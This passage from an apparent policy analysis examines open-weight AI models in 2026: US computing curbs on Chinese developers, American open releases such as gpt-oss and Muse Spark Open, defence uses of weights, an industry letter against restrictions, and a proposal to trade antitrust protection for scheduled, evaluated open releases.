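The United States could also reduce the supply. Since 19 November, an American rule has covered some data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was due in November, may slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule would hurt Z.AI less in the long run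 if Huawei's chips prove good enough for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether they are.

Longer gaps between releases would leave users further behind the closed frontier, even if every new model stayed open. If each model is four to seven months behind when it is released, as AISI estimates for hacking, a user who gets a new one every six months is 10 to 13 months behind just before the next one arrives. With a new model once a year, that rises to 16 to 19 months.

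Many governments would be affected if foreign developers stopped releasing open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, which includes 50 government-backed efforts to build language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 started from somebody else's open weights and another four combined this with training from scratch. More than half of the 40 therefore depend at least partly on a foreign supplier, unless they chose a domestic base. They could keep improving the weights they have, but fine-tuning alone seldom turns an old model into a frontier one. The governments would have to pay for much larger training runs, join forces or find another supplier. Until October, no American open model could plausibly replace the best Chinese ones.

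### The American response

In July 2025, the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* made open models a US national aim. It argued that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research and therefore had "geostrategic value". Its domestic reasons were that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data in-house, and scientists can run experiments that need access to the weights.

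The plan left each developer free to decide whether to publish. It recommended making computing power easier for academics and start-ups to rent, and asked officials to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. None of these steps would pay a company to give away a frontier model, so the plan didn't remove the main reason leading American developers keep theirs closed.

Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. CAISI has since found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model it tested, so open weights can be fairly secure. OpenAI risked little revenue because it kept its stronger models closed, and a free model could win over customers who weren't allowed to send their data to a hosted service. But the Manhattan Institute thinks such occasional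 releases don't help a business that needs to know when the next model will come.

After years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, claimed it was the most capable American open-weight model so far. Three days earlier Meta had announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept both closed, so like OpenAI it released openly a model that was no longer its best.

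Meta says that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open together. With 512 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold the model's 816 billion weights at one byte per weight, with some room to spare. A small office could therefore run a strong model, though most households could not. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders can alter it, and that Meta judged it to have met the company's own release criteria.

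Congress has done less. Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026. A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), and it then needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would mostly give buyers better information. The Commerce Department would look for obstacles to the use of American open models, assess the risks of those from China and other adversaries, and publish comparisons of their cost and performance. Evans's summary does not mention a ban on Chinese models or money for American ones.

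### Why defence agencies want weights they can run

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most customers to hold a model's weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, gives preliminary reasons to think a varied supply of open models would help the US military. The military could choose among competing suppliers, run AI more securely, and adapt models to uses that no company had planned for.

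Competition among contractors matters because military equipment often outlasts the companies that made it and the contracts that cover it. If the Pentagon has a model's weights and the right to alter them, it can hire a different contractor to maintain the system. But even the governments that helped pay for the F-35 must rely on the manufacturer for deeper changes to the aircraft.

An agency can't reach a model on a company's public servers from a classified network with no internet connection. If it has the weights, it can install them on that network or aboard a drone, fine-tune them on classified reports, and test them without revealing what it is testing for. It also keeps a working model if the supplier ends the contract.

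These are reasons for an agency to want its own copy of the weights, but the copy needn't be public. A company can install a closed model on a government's isolated computers, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. Keeping the copy private also stops an enemy from practising on an identical model. The public version is better for an agency that can't afford such a deal or that wants many contractors to know the model already. An allied ministry may have to use the public version if the US government won't let it have a private copy, and it would still need skilled staff. theCUBE Research, an industry analyst, gives open weights eight out of ten for letting their owner operate a system independently, but warns that an owner who hires someone else to run it loses some of that independence.

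### The fight over restrictions

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry open letter against restricting open weights. Its 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

The signatories make two main arguments. The first is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models that they can study and run themselves. The second is that if a few companies control all the advanced models, customers pay more and one failure can affect everyone. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, and want the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal measures. They want more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and no "premature restrictions".

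The prices and growth of Chinese models support the argument about competition well, but the argument about defence is less complete. Hugging Face's experience shows that a defender may need weights in an emergency. However, the best open models are still months behind the best closed ones, so defenders also need hosted access to closed models to match the strongest attackers. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", yet they concede that nobody can recall published weights, which will have spread by the time anyone demonstrates a harm.

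Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open weights and also opposes releasing powerful models without testing them first. This fits the irreversibility of release better than either a ban or no rule at all, provided that a failed test can actually stop a release. It also suits Anthropic, which sells hosted access and would benefit if free competitors had to spend more time and money on testing. The other parties have interests too:

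| Party | Position or practice | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes early restrictions | Chips for training and running models |
| Microsoft, Dell and IBM | Signed the letter | Computers, cloud services and support |
| Hugging Face | Signed the letter | Services for people who share and use open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed the letter | Stakes in start-ups, many of which need cheap models |
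| Meta | Signed the letter, keeps its best models closed | Mostly advertising |
| OpenAI | Publishes some weaker models | Access to its closed models |
| Anthropic | Wants tests before release | Access to its closed models |
| Alibaba | Publishes many models, withheld its latest flagship | Cloud computing and hosted models |

President Trump's allies are also divided. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies, and some officials want to restrict American companies' access to Chinese models. David Sacks objected to limits on American models after the Hugging Face attack. The government could both keep Chinese models out and loosen the limits on American ones, but American start-ups that now build on cheap Chinese models would then need an American replacement. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose Silicon Valley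 district is home to Nvidia, told Rogin and Frankel that America can't lead with closed models alone and must compete in open ones too.

Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving this protection to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would let customers plan ahead, and the protection would give the laboratories something in return for the revenue they gave up.

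The institute admits that the models would have to beat Chinese ones, be safe to publish and not threaten the laboratories' intellectual property, and that few may meet all three conditions. If open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, an American release would have to be newer than that to take the lead. In December 2026, a six-month-old American flagship would be Fable 5, which the government barred foreigners from using in June. A laboratory could publish a version with weaker hacking skills, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and still compete on ordinary office work and programming.

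The schedule and the tests could also conflict. If an evaluator fails a model, the laboratory must either miss its date or publish something weaker, and politicians who want to release a model before China does will press the evaluator to pass it. Congress would have to let a laboratory keep its antitrust protection after an honest failure. Otherwise, the laboratory would have a reason to hide the danger.
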